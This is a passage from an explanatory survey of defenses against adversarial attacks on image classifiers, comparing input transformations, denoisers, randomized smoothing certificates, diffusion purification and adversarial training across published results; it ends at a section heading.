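A "frozen" classifier may already have been trained on the transformation that a defense uses. Guo and colleagues' simplest defense cuts 30 random crops from the image, enlarges them and averages the network's predictions. With this defense, the original network classified 40 to 60 percent of the attacked images correctly, more than with smoothing or quilting. They point out that the network's ordinary training included random crops but none of the other transformations.

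### Defense-GAN

PCA projects an image onto a flat subspace. Defense-GAN instead projects it onto the set of images that a generative model can produce. The model is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G learns to turn a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image while a second network tries to tell its output from real images. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a GAN on clean images. For each input x, the defense then looks for the z that minimizes

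||G(z) − x||²

and gives G(z) to the classifier in place of x. It searches by gradient descent from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

Samangouei and colleagues argued that retraining should be unnecessary if the generator is good enough to reproduce clean images almost exactly, because a classifier trained on the originals should then work equally well on the reconstructions. They tested this by training one version of each classifier on original images and another on reconstructions.

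The attacker in these tests trained a substitute network, starting from 150 images and querying the target classifier for more labels. The attacker then used the fast gradient sign method on the substitute. Both versions therefore faced a transfer attack, and neither had the advantage that the vaccinated networks had in the JPEG tests. On MNIST, each version was ahead in four of the eight pairings of classifier and substitute, and they never differed by more than one point. On Fashion-MNIST, the version trained on originals was ahead in five of the eight, by up to 8 points.

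In a further test on Fashion-MNIST with another classifier, Samangouei and colleagues varied how thoroughly the defense searched for the best z. The results show when retraining matters:

| Random starts | Steps per start | Clean accuracy, trained on originals | Clean accuracy, trained on reconstructions | Accuracy under attack, trained on originals | Accuracy under attack, trained on reconstructions |
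|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 56.0% | 84.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 81.9% | 91.0% | 42.2% | 48.1% |
| 10 | 1,600 | 91.3% | 96.4% | 49.5% | 53.4% |

When the search used a single start, the reconstructions were poor, and retraining raised clean accuracy by 28 points but accuracy under attack by only 1 point. With more thorough searches, retraining raised clean accuracy by only 5 points. The retrained classifier had mostly learned to classify images despite the generator's errors, which is consistent with the results for quilting.

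A longer search can weaken the defense. On MNIST, accuracy under attack peaked at around 400 search steps and then fell, while clean accuracy kept rising. Samangouei and colleagues explain that with too many steps, the generator begins to reproduce the perturbation as well as the digit.

They also ran white-box attacks, but only on classifiers trained on reconstructions. On MNIST, these classifiers kept at least 91.6 percent accuracy. Classifiers trained on originals were not given the same test, so the result doesn't show the effect of retraining. The attacks also turned out to be too weak.

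### Attacking the transformation and the classifier together

In 2014, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio demonstrated a difficulty that all these defenses face. They trained a denoising network that removed much of the perturbation from adversarial images. But when they stacked it on the original classifier and attacked the two as a single network, they found new adversarial examples with even smaller perturbations. Wang and colleagues later raised the same objection to denoising defenses.

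The attack on the stacked network works because both parts have usable gradients. Some later defenses therefore used transformations without usable gradients. Guo and colleagues wrote that a strong transformation should be random and non-differentiable, meaning it has no gradient for an attacker to follow.

A defense that stops attacks only by depriving the attacker of useful gradients is said to rely on gradient masking. The adversarial examples are still there, but the usual search doesn't find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defense can cause this:

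- It includes a step such as rounding, whose gradient is zero or undefined.
- It makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is misleading for the next.
- It runs a long loop of computation, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on its way back through the loop.

If a defense includes a step such as rounding, the attacker can run the real defense to get the label, but replace that step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. A transformation that cleans an image returns something close to its input, so the simplest replacement is a function that returns its input unchanged.

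We can try this on the first spam filter, which blocks an email when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive. Suppose the company rounds both numbers to the nearest whole number before computing the score. The email at (2, 1) still scores 5. Small changes to either number have no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack can't use it to choose a direction.

A spammer who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient gets the direction (3, 4), as before. Moving the email 0.84 in the opposite direction takes it to about (1.5, 0.33), with the first number just below 1.5. The company rounds this to (1, 0), which scores −2, so the email gets through. Without rounding, the spammer had to move the email by 1, so the rounded filter is easier to fool even though it has no useful gradient.

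To attack a defense that makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of those choices and follows the average. This method, called expectation over transformation, finds a perturbation that works for most of the choices the defense might make. One defense randomly resized each image and padded its edges. Its designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of random choices and reduced the network's accuracy to 32.8 percent. The designers thought an attack over many more choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and reduced the accuracy to zero.

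The attacker can sometimes avoid a long loop. To attack Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues searched for a z whose image G(z) looked like the original digit but that the classifier mislabeled. They succeeded every time, with perturbations only 46 percent larger than those needed without a defense. The generator could therefore produce adversarial examples, and a perfect projection would leave them unchanged.

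The real Defense-GAN did better than a perfect one would have, because its inexact search moved these images to other points. An attack that used approximate gradients still reduced its accuracy to 55 percent.

Gradient masking often leaves signs that a defender can check for. More iterations should never make an attack weaker, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as one transferred from another network. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably at fault, and the measured robustness is too high.

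### Which of the broken defenses used retraining?

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of them completely and Defense-GAN partially. Four of the seven transform the input in a way that bears on the comparison between frozen and retrained classifiers:

| Defense | Classifier in the re-test | Accuracy in the earlier tests | Accuracy in the re-test |
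|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and quilting | Standard ImageNet network | Over 60% for the strongest versions | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a generative model | Ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Standard MNIST network | 92–99% under the Carlini-Wagner attack | 55% |
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | CIFAR-10 network trained on encoded images | 50% | 0% |

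The re-test of smoothing and quilting used a standard network, with no mention of retraining on transformed images. It shows that these transformations fail when the classifier isn't retrained, but it didn't test the retrained networks that Guo and colleagues considered their best defense. Similarly, the figures of 92 to 99 percent for Defense-GAN came from classifiers trained on reconstructions, while the re-test used an ordinary classifier.

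Thermometer encoding is the only retraining defense among the four. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A network built for ordinary pixels can't take this as input, so the defender has to train a new one.

The encoding jumps from one level to the next, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A special attack built by its designers left accuracy at 50 percent with a budget of 0.031 per pixel. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 1 percent at half that budget and to zero at the full budget, so the network was no more robust than one trained on ordinary images.

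The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy. In their own tests, however, attacks transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67 percent, which is a sign of gradient masking. The new attack lowered it to 30 percent, compared with about 50 percent for adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network was trained on the designers' weaker attack and wasn't robust to a stronger one.

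### Many random transformations

A large number of random transformations might be harder for an attacker to average over. In 2019, Edward Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies a random selection of weak transformations to each image in a random order. They trained the classifier on images transformed in the same way, so this is a retraining defense. In their tests on ImageNet, it held up well against attacks that approximated the gradient and averaged over the randomness.

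Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues re-examined this result in 2022. They found that the gradient approximation in the original test was ineffective, so the test probably overstated the defense's robustness. They then built the strongest defense of this kind that they could and designed a better attack, which broke it on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adding adversarial training made the defense much more robust.

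An adaptive attack can fail because its approximation is poor, even when its general method is right. A defender who wants to show that a transformation works has to try several approximations and report the worst result.

### Compression that produces realistic images

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, applied this approach to JPEG and to newer compression methods based on neural networks. Their classifiers were frozen ImageNet networks. They measured accuracy under projected gradient descent, in most tests with ten steps, and varied how the attacker obtained the gradient:

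- from the compression model itself, or a smooth version of it in the case of JPEG
- by pretending that compression does nothing
- from a separate network trained to imitate the compression model.

They also tried attacks designed to distort the compressed image as much as possible, and attacks that used the gradient from a different setting of the same compression model.

JPEG compression failed against attacks adapted to it. With a ResNet and a budget of 4/255 per pixel, accuracy was 65.7 percent when the attacker didn't know about the compression, but 5.2 percent under the strongest adaptive attack. At a budget of 8/255, that attack reduced accuracy to 0.2 percent.

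When the attack used the real gradients of Hyperprior, a learned method, accuracy was 78.8 percent, the same as on clean images. The attack did about as well when Räber and colleagues replaced these gradients with random noise, so the real gradients were useless to the attacker. With gradients from the imitating network, accuracy fell to 1 percent.

The compression models that did better were the ones that produced more realistic images. A compression model usually learns to keep its output close to the input, which tends to produce blurred or artificial textures when it has little information to work with. The more realistic models also learn to make their outputs, as a group, resemble natural photographs. For example, such a model may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and fill in a plausible one.

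In one model, called CRDR, the user can adjust the realism directly. Räber and colleagues ran attacks of different lengths on 5,000 images using its real gradients:

| Realism setting | Clean accuracy | Budget 4/255, 10 steps | Budget 4/255, 400 steps | Budget 8/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| High | 62.0% | 36.1% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

High realism more than doubled accuracy under the longer attack at the smaller budget. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of this gain, because the network kept 31 percent of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17 percent with low realism. The two settings seemed to mask gradients to a similar extent, so masking probably doesn't explain the difference.

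But the defense looked nearly twice as robust under the ten-step attack as under the longer one. At 8/255, little robustness remained even with high realism. Räber and colleagues take their results as evidence that realism makes attacks genuinely harder, and call for stronger attacks to test this.

Räber and colleagues attribute the effect partly to realistic images staying close to what the classifier saw in training. Vaccination addresses the same mismatch by retraining the classifier on compressed images. The three-feature example in the discussion of linear classifiers showed that a better reconstruction can let a frozen classifier match a retrained one. Räber and colleagues didn't retrain any classifiers on compressed images, so their study doesn't show which approach works better against an adaptive attacker.

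### What retraining added against adaptive attacks

None of these studies compared frozen and retrained classifiers under the same transformation and the same full adaptive attack. The quilting experiment came closest, but its attacker, who had each network's parameters, ignored the transformation. In that experiment, retraining added little or nothing to accuracy under attack. An attacker who also approximated the transformation's gradient would probably have reduced both networks' accuracy further.

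When an attacker had full knowledge of a retrained network, accuracy with thermometer encoding fell to zero, and random transformations also failed. Training on transformed images still optimizes only for accuracy on clean inputs, so the retrained network can depend on the same fragile patterns as the original unless the transformation removes them.

Retraining therefore still helps most clearly under white-box attack when PCA is used with linear and fully connected classifiers. For compression, smoothing and generative models, the proven benefit of retraining is higher accuracy on clean images, which improves most when the transformation leaves heavy artifacts.

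## What do provable guarantees show about denoising and retraining?

Test results for frozen and retrained classifiers depend on which attacks the researchers try, so a weak attack can make a defense look better than it is. A certificate avoids this problem because it proves, for one input, that no change smaller than a stated radius can alter the classifier's label. The proof covers every attack within that radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

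Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius. A defense can be more robust than anyone can prove, so the fairest comparisons of denoising and retraining certify both with the same method. Randomized smoothing can do this because it works with any classifier, frozen or retrained.

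### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary "base" classifier and build a smoothed classifier from it. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier most often gives to noisy copies of the input. Each copy has an independent random number added to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The procedure has four steps:

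1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify many more noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get the candidate class.
3. Use the count to calculate p, a lower bound on the true probability of that class, with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the class with a certified l2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be to exceed a share p of a normal distribution. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

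To see where the formula comes from, suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ, which shifts all the noisy copies too. We know only that the base classifier gave the candidate class to a share p of the original copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst base classifier consistent with this has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, the candidate class still has a probability of at least

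Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ||δ||/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ||δ|| is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, a shift of 0.4 could lower the probability from 90 percent to 68 percent at worst, and a shift of 0.64 could lower it to 50 percent.

The first spam filter, with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, provides a check on the certified radius. The email at (2, 1) scores 5 and is 1 away from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes the score by a standard deviation of 2.5, so the original score is two standard deviations above zero. The filter therefore blocks 97.7 percent of the noisy copies, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the exact distance to the boundary. Smoothing never changes a linear classifier's labels, so it adds no robustness.

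Large radii require a lot of noise, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, p is only 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and an attacker may be able to make the system abstain even when they can't make it return a wrong label.

### Why ordinary classifiers fail on noise

The formula works for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognizes noisy images. For a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an l2 norm of about 97, nearly 200 times a typical certified radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise drowns out the much smaller adversarial change. But the noisy images are also unlike those in an ordinary training set.

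They therefore trained the base classifier on images with the same level of noise, which makes this a retraining defense with added noise as the transformation. Their 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet had a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a radius of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. A change with an l2 norm of 1.0 could alter a thousand pixel values by 8 each, on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

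Newer versions of smoothing still depend on training with added noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for three earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 0.5. Their certified accuracy was 10 to 13 percent with ordinary training, which is close to guessing, and 56 to 70 percent with noise added during training.

### A denoiser in front of a frozen classifier

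The alternative is to remove the noise before classification. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a denoising network in front of a frozen classifier and smoothed the two as a single model. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy of the image, and the classifier labels the result.

Earlier denoising defenses tried to remove the attacker's perturbation, and failed once attackers targeted the denoiser and classifier together. This denoiser only has to remove noise the defender added. Even an attacker who knows every parameter cannot change the label within the certified radius, because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier as a single base classifier.

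Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two objectives. One minimizes the squared difference between the denoised and original images. The other, the stability objective, rewards the denoiser when the frozen classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the original. Denoisers trained for stability sometimes left strange artifacts in the images but produced better certificates. The certificates depended on whether the frozen classifier could still recognize the image, which isn't the same as how closely the image matched the original.

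The stability objective requires the classifier's gradients, so when these were unavailable, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on other classifiers. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Base classifier | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
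| Ordinary network, no denoiser | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Frozen network, denoiser trained on other classifiers | 31 | 12 | 4 | 45 | 20 | 13 |
| Frozen network, denoiser trained with its gradients | 33 | 14 | 6 | 56 | 41 | 19 |
| Network trained on noisy images | 52 | 39 | 29 | 59 | 45 | 21 |

Retraining did better than denoising at every radius, narrowly on CIFAR-10 and by a wide margin on ImageNet. The 52 percent is slightly above the 49 percent that Cohen and colleagues reported. Salman and colleagues described the noise-trained network as an "upper limit" for their method, because its developers can train the whole classifier.

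But sometimes the classifier can't be retrained. Salman and colleagues also put their denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's, and obtained certificates without access to the models. They tested only 100 images, with 100 noisy copies of each.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

A better denoiser changed the result. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used publicly available diffusion models and classifiers without training either. A diffusion model learns to recover an image x from mixtures of the form

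√α·x + √(1 − α)·noise,

where α falls as the noise increases. Dividing by √α gives the original image plus noise with variance (1 − α)/α. The defender chooses α so that this variance equals σ², scales the noisy image by √α, and runs the denoiser. For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8.

They ran the denoiser once per copy instead of using the many small steps that generate a picture from scratch. The multi-step process adds fresh noise at each step and tends to introduce realistic details that were not in the original. A single step gives a blurrier image, but classifiers classified it correctly more often.

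Training on many noise levels seems to explain much of the improvement over earlier denoisers. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5, and a frozen CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 60.1 percent of the images it denoised at that noise level. The same classifier correctly labelled 72.3 percent of the images denoised by a standard diffusion model, which was trained on a wide range of noise levels.

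The next table compares their frozen classifiers with plain noise training and with the best result from more specialized training methods. Some of those methods train on attacks against the smoothed classifier, and others combine several networks. All figures are certified accuracies in percent.

| Dataset and radius | Frozen classifier with diffusion denoiser | Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | Best specialized training |
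|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 71.1 | 49.0 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54.3 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 38.1 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 76.7 | 61.0 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 63.0 | 43.0 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 45.3 | 32.0 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 39.8 |

The frozen classifiers beat plain noise training at every radius, but they beat the best specialized methods only at small radii. Carlini and colleagues claim a lead on ImageNet up to a radius of 2, although a specialized method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0 in their own results. Those differences are small for a test on 1,000 images, so it is safer to treat them as a tie. At 3.0, the frozen classifier was clearly behind.

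Each figure in the table also uses the best of several noise levels for that radius, but a deployed system has to use one level for all radii. With σ = 0.25, the frozen ImageNet classifier reached its 71.1 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 but had no certificates at 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it reached 29.5 percent at 2.0 but only 50.0 percent at 0.5.

### Better classifiers, extra data and fine-tuning

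The frozen classifiers also had the advantage of size and, on CIFAR-10, extra training data. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a model with 305 million parameters, while Cohen and colleagues had used a 50-layer ResNet. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used an 87-million-parameter vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of network, that had first been trained on a much larger image collection.

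To measure how much this helped, Carlini and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with 36 million parameters trained only on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned both classifiers, continuing their training on images that had been noised and then denoised. The fine-tuned versions are therefore retraining defenses.

| Classifier behind the diffusion denoiser | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
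|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, frozen | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| ViT with extra data, frozen | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT with extra data, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Switching from the frozen Wide-ResNet to the frozen ViT added 5 to 7 points. The two models differ in design, size and training data, so the test doesn't show which difference caused the gain. Without the ViT, the frozen approach no longer led at any radius. The best specialized method without extra data had 71.0 percent at radius 0.25 and 39.8 percent at radius 1.0.

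Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet added 6 points at the smallest radius and 10 at the largest, enough to match or beat the frozen ViT at every radius without extra data. Fine-tuning the ViT added only 2 to 3 points, probably because it was already more accurate on imperfectly denoised images.

Fine-tuning helps because denoising is never exact. If the true noise is σε and the denoiser estimates it as σε̂, the denoised image is

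x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The frozen classifier therefore receives the original image plus an error it never saw in training. More noise usually means a larger error, which fits the larger gains at larger radii. A better denoiser can have a similar effect to fine-tuning. At σ = 1.0, a more advanced multi-step denoiser that adds no fresh noise raised the frozen Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8 to 53.8 percent, almost equal to the ViT's 54.0 percent. These results support the earlier point that a good enough reconstruction can make retraining unnecessary, although they are not certified accuracies.

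### The same network with each remedy

The cleanest comparison uses one network design throughout. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) put a diffusion denoiser in front of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the same network design that Cohen and colleagues had used for noise training.

They also proposed a stronger kind of fine-tuning. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it by gradient ascent to make the denoised image harder to classify, and train the classifier on the result. This is a form of adversarial training that searches over the defender's noise instead of attacks on the input.

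| Training of the 110-layer ResNet | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images, no denoiser | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Clean images, frozen behind denoiser | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned on denoised images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the hardest denoised images | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

When noise training and a denoiser used the same network design, their certified accuracies differed by at most 2.2 points, which is within the sampling error for the 500 images that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified. This suggests that much of the frozen approach's lead over plain noise training in 2022 came from better classifiers. Using such a classifier without retraining it is still an advantage, but training the same large classifiers on noisy images might have improved them too, and these studies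 did not test that.

The tie does not hold on every dataset. On MNIST, a frozen network behind a diffusion denoiser had a certified accuracy of 89.0 percent at a radius of 1.25, compared with 50.6 percent for plain noise training. The best specialized training without a denoiser reached 88.3 percent and had higher clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on denoised images worked much better than denoising or retraining alone. It nearly doubled certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. Specialized training without a denoiser still had the highest certified accuracy at the two smallest radii, 74.9 and 63.4 percent, but the best networks trained this way used extra data.

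On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a larger classifier and found the same order. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 54 percent with the frozen classifier, 59 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 64 percent after fine-tuning on the hardest images. At a radius of 3.0, the figures were 13, 22 and 29 percent. They certified only 100 images, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

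Some denoised images no longer show the original object, and training on them with the original label could mislead the classifier. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the original classifier's confidence to identify and exclude such images. It reports the best certified accuracy among denoised-smoothing methods at every radius tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

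### PCA as a denoiser

Projection can serve the same purpose as a denoiser. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, while most of an image's content lies in a few of them. Discarding the other directions therefore removes much more noise than content.

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, used this idea on CIFAR-10. Each colour channel has 1,024 numbers, and they kept 200 principal components. Projection reduces the noise to √(200/1,024), or 44 percent, of its original length. In principle, the defender can therefore add noise 2.3 times as strong without increasing the amount that reaches the classifier, but about half that factor worked well in practice, so the added noise was only slightly stronger than without projection.

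They added the projection to a convolutional network as its first layer and trained the network on attacks against its smoothed version. They compared this with the same training without projection. When certified accuracy was required to be at least 35 percent at a radius of 1.0, the network had a clean accuracy of about 65 percent with projection and about 50 percent without it. At very small radii, the version without projection did better, because projection loses some detail.

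This result is more favorable to PCA than Carlini and Wagner's finding that it gave a convolutional network no extra robustness. The two results are compatible because Carlini and Wagner's attacker could use the directions PCA kept, while smoothing adds random noise, some of which falls in the directions PCA removes. Awasthi and colleagues trained their networks with the projection in place, so their results show the value of retraining with PCA but not whether a frozen network would have done as well.

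Projection also helps with l-infinity budgets. A change of ε to each of n coordinates has an l2 norm of ε√n, so the simplest way to get an l-infinity certificate is to divide the l2 radius by √n, which is 55.4 for CIFAR-10. After projection, only the part of the change inside the kept subspace reaches the classifier. Awasthi and colleagues used sparse PCA to find a projection for which this part has an l2 norm of at most 30.2ε, so the same l2 radius gives an l-infinity certificate 1.8 times as large. Their l-infinity budget applies to the strengths of wave patterns like those in JPEG, so the certificates do not apply to the usual budget per pixel.

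### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent results with diffusion denoisers come from combining denoising with retraining. In 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed a new state of the art for their fine-tuning method. The version without fine-tuning remains a common benchmark. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares its faster method with the 2022 ImageNet results and reports that the method beat every competitor except those that use diffusion models.

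Other researchers still train only the denoiser. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) puts a denoiser with about 10 million parameters in front of a network that turns images into features. It trains the denoiser to restore the image and preserve its features, two objectives similar to those Salman and colleagues used. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) removes the separate classifier and uses the diffusion model itself to classify noisy images.

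The main alternative to smoothing is to build the guarantee into the network. A function is 1-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most d. Suppose each class score is 1-Lipschitz and the top score leads the next by 0.8. Moving the input by less than 0.4 lowers the top score by less than 0.4 and raises any other score by less than 0.4, so the top class stays the same. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such networks can certify an input in a single pass, without noisy copies. Their robustness comes from training under this constraint rather than from transforming the input.

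According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the two leading approaches for l2 certificates. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters. It argues that smoothing is unsuitable when a guarantee must be absolute, because smoothing can wrongly certify an input.

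Smoothing can still certify more images than a Lipschitz network, even at a larger radius. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10 with 81.6 percent clean accuracy and 42.5 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. The fine-tuned Wide-ResNet behind a diffusion denoiser had 63.8 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, though each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

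## Can diffusion purification match adversarial training?

The certificates from diffusion denoisers mostly cover l2 budgets. For l-infinity budgets, which most published tests use, researchers still compare defenses by attacking them. Adversarial training and diffusion purification lead these comparisons. Adversarial training makes the classifier itself more robust, while diffusion purification, the most developed form of reconstruction, cleans each input and usually leaves the classifier unchanged.

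### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters θ to minimize the average loss on unmodified inputs. The loss L measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label. Adversarial training instead minimizes the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget ε:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ||δ|| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

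Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put the method in this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, run PGD against the current network to find a change within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible.
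3. Hold those changes fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images.

The next step computes new attacks on a new batch, because the network has changed and the old attacks may no longer be the worst ones.

The first spam filter shows the effect of a single training step. It gives the spam email at (2, 1) the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 = 5. With the common loss ln(1 + e^(−score)), the loss is 0.007. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 moves the email to (1.7, 0.6), where the score is 2.5 and the loss is 0.079. One gradient step on the altered email, with a learning rate of 1, changes the weights from (3, 4) to about (3.13, 4.05) and the constant from −5 to −4.92. The altered email now scores 2.82. A step on the original email would have changed the weights about a ninth as much, because the filter already classified it confidently.

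Unlike retraining on reduced features, adversarial training removes no information and does not change test inputs. In the earlier three-feature example, adversarial training at an l2 budget of 0.5 would favor x₁ without anyone identifying x₃ as the fragile feature. Its weakness is that the developer must choose a norm and a budget before training.

### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Francesco Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It fixes the perturbation budget at 8/255 per pixel (l-infinity) or 0.5 (l2) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 (l-infinity) for ImageNet.

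Adversarially trained networks dominate the rankings. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) trained a very large Wide-ResNet that reached 73.7 percent robust accuracy and 93.7 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the l-infinity category. *MeanSparse* (2024) then added a step that suppresses small variations in such a network's internal features, raising robust accuracy to 75.3 percent. On ImageNet, the same method raised an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 59.6 to 62.1 percent.

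Much of the recent progress in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 came from extra training images produced by diffusion models. Diffusion purification uses the same kind of model to clean inputs at test time.

RobustBench requires classifiers to be deterministic, to generally have non-zero gradients, and to run no optimization loop at test time. Defenses that break these rules often rely on gradient masking. Standard diffusion purification breaks the first rule because it adds random noise to every input, and some newer purifiers also break the third. Purifiers' AutoAttack scores are therefore not leaderboard results, since the rules exclude these defenses and AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard test, was not designed for them.

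### How DiffPure cleans an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. The defense treats every input in the same way:

1. Mix the image with random noise, as in the diffusion model's training.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards in many small steps to remove the noise.
3. Pass the resulting image to the frozen classifier.

Unlike the certified defenses in the previous section, DiffPure uses many steps to produce one realistic image and normally classifies only that image. It offers no certificate when used this way.

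How well the defense works depends on the noise level. A common schedule for CIFAR-10 uses the first 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 relative to the image. That is more than five times the l-infinity budget of 8/255, or 0.031, so the noise masks most of the perturbation, but a person can still recognize the object.

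Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as the noise increases. But *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee a purified image of the right class. Enough noise makes any two images look alike, including images of different classes.

A one-dimensional example shows the trade-off in choosing how much noise to add. Suppose the images of two classes lie near −1 and 1, and an attacker has moved an image from 1 to −0.1. An idealized purifier adds noise to each image, then moves it to the nearer class. Without noise, it always returns the attacked image to the wrong class. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives the attacked image a 37 percent chance of returning to the right class, and almost every clean image returns correctly. With a standard deviation of 1, the attacked image's chance rises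 to 46 percent, but 16 percent of clean images end up in the wrong class.

### Why DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

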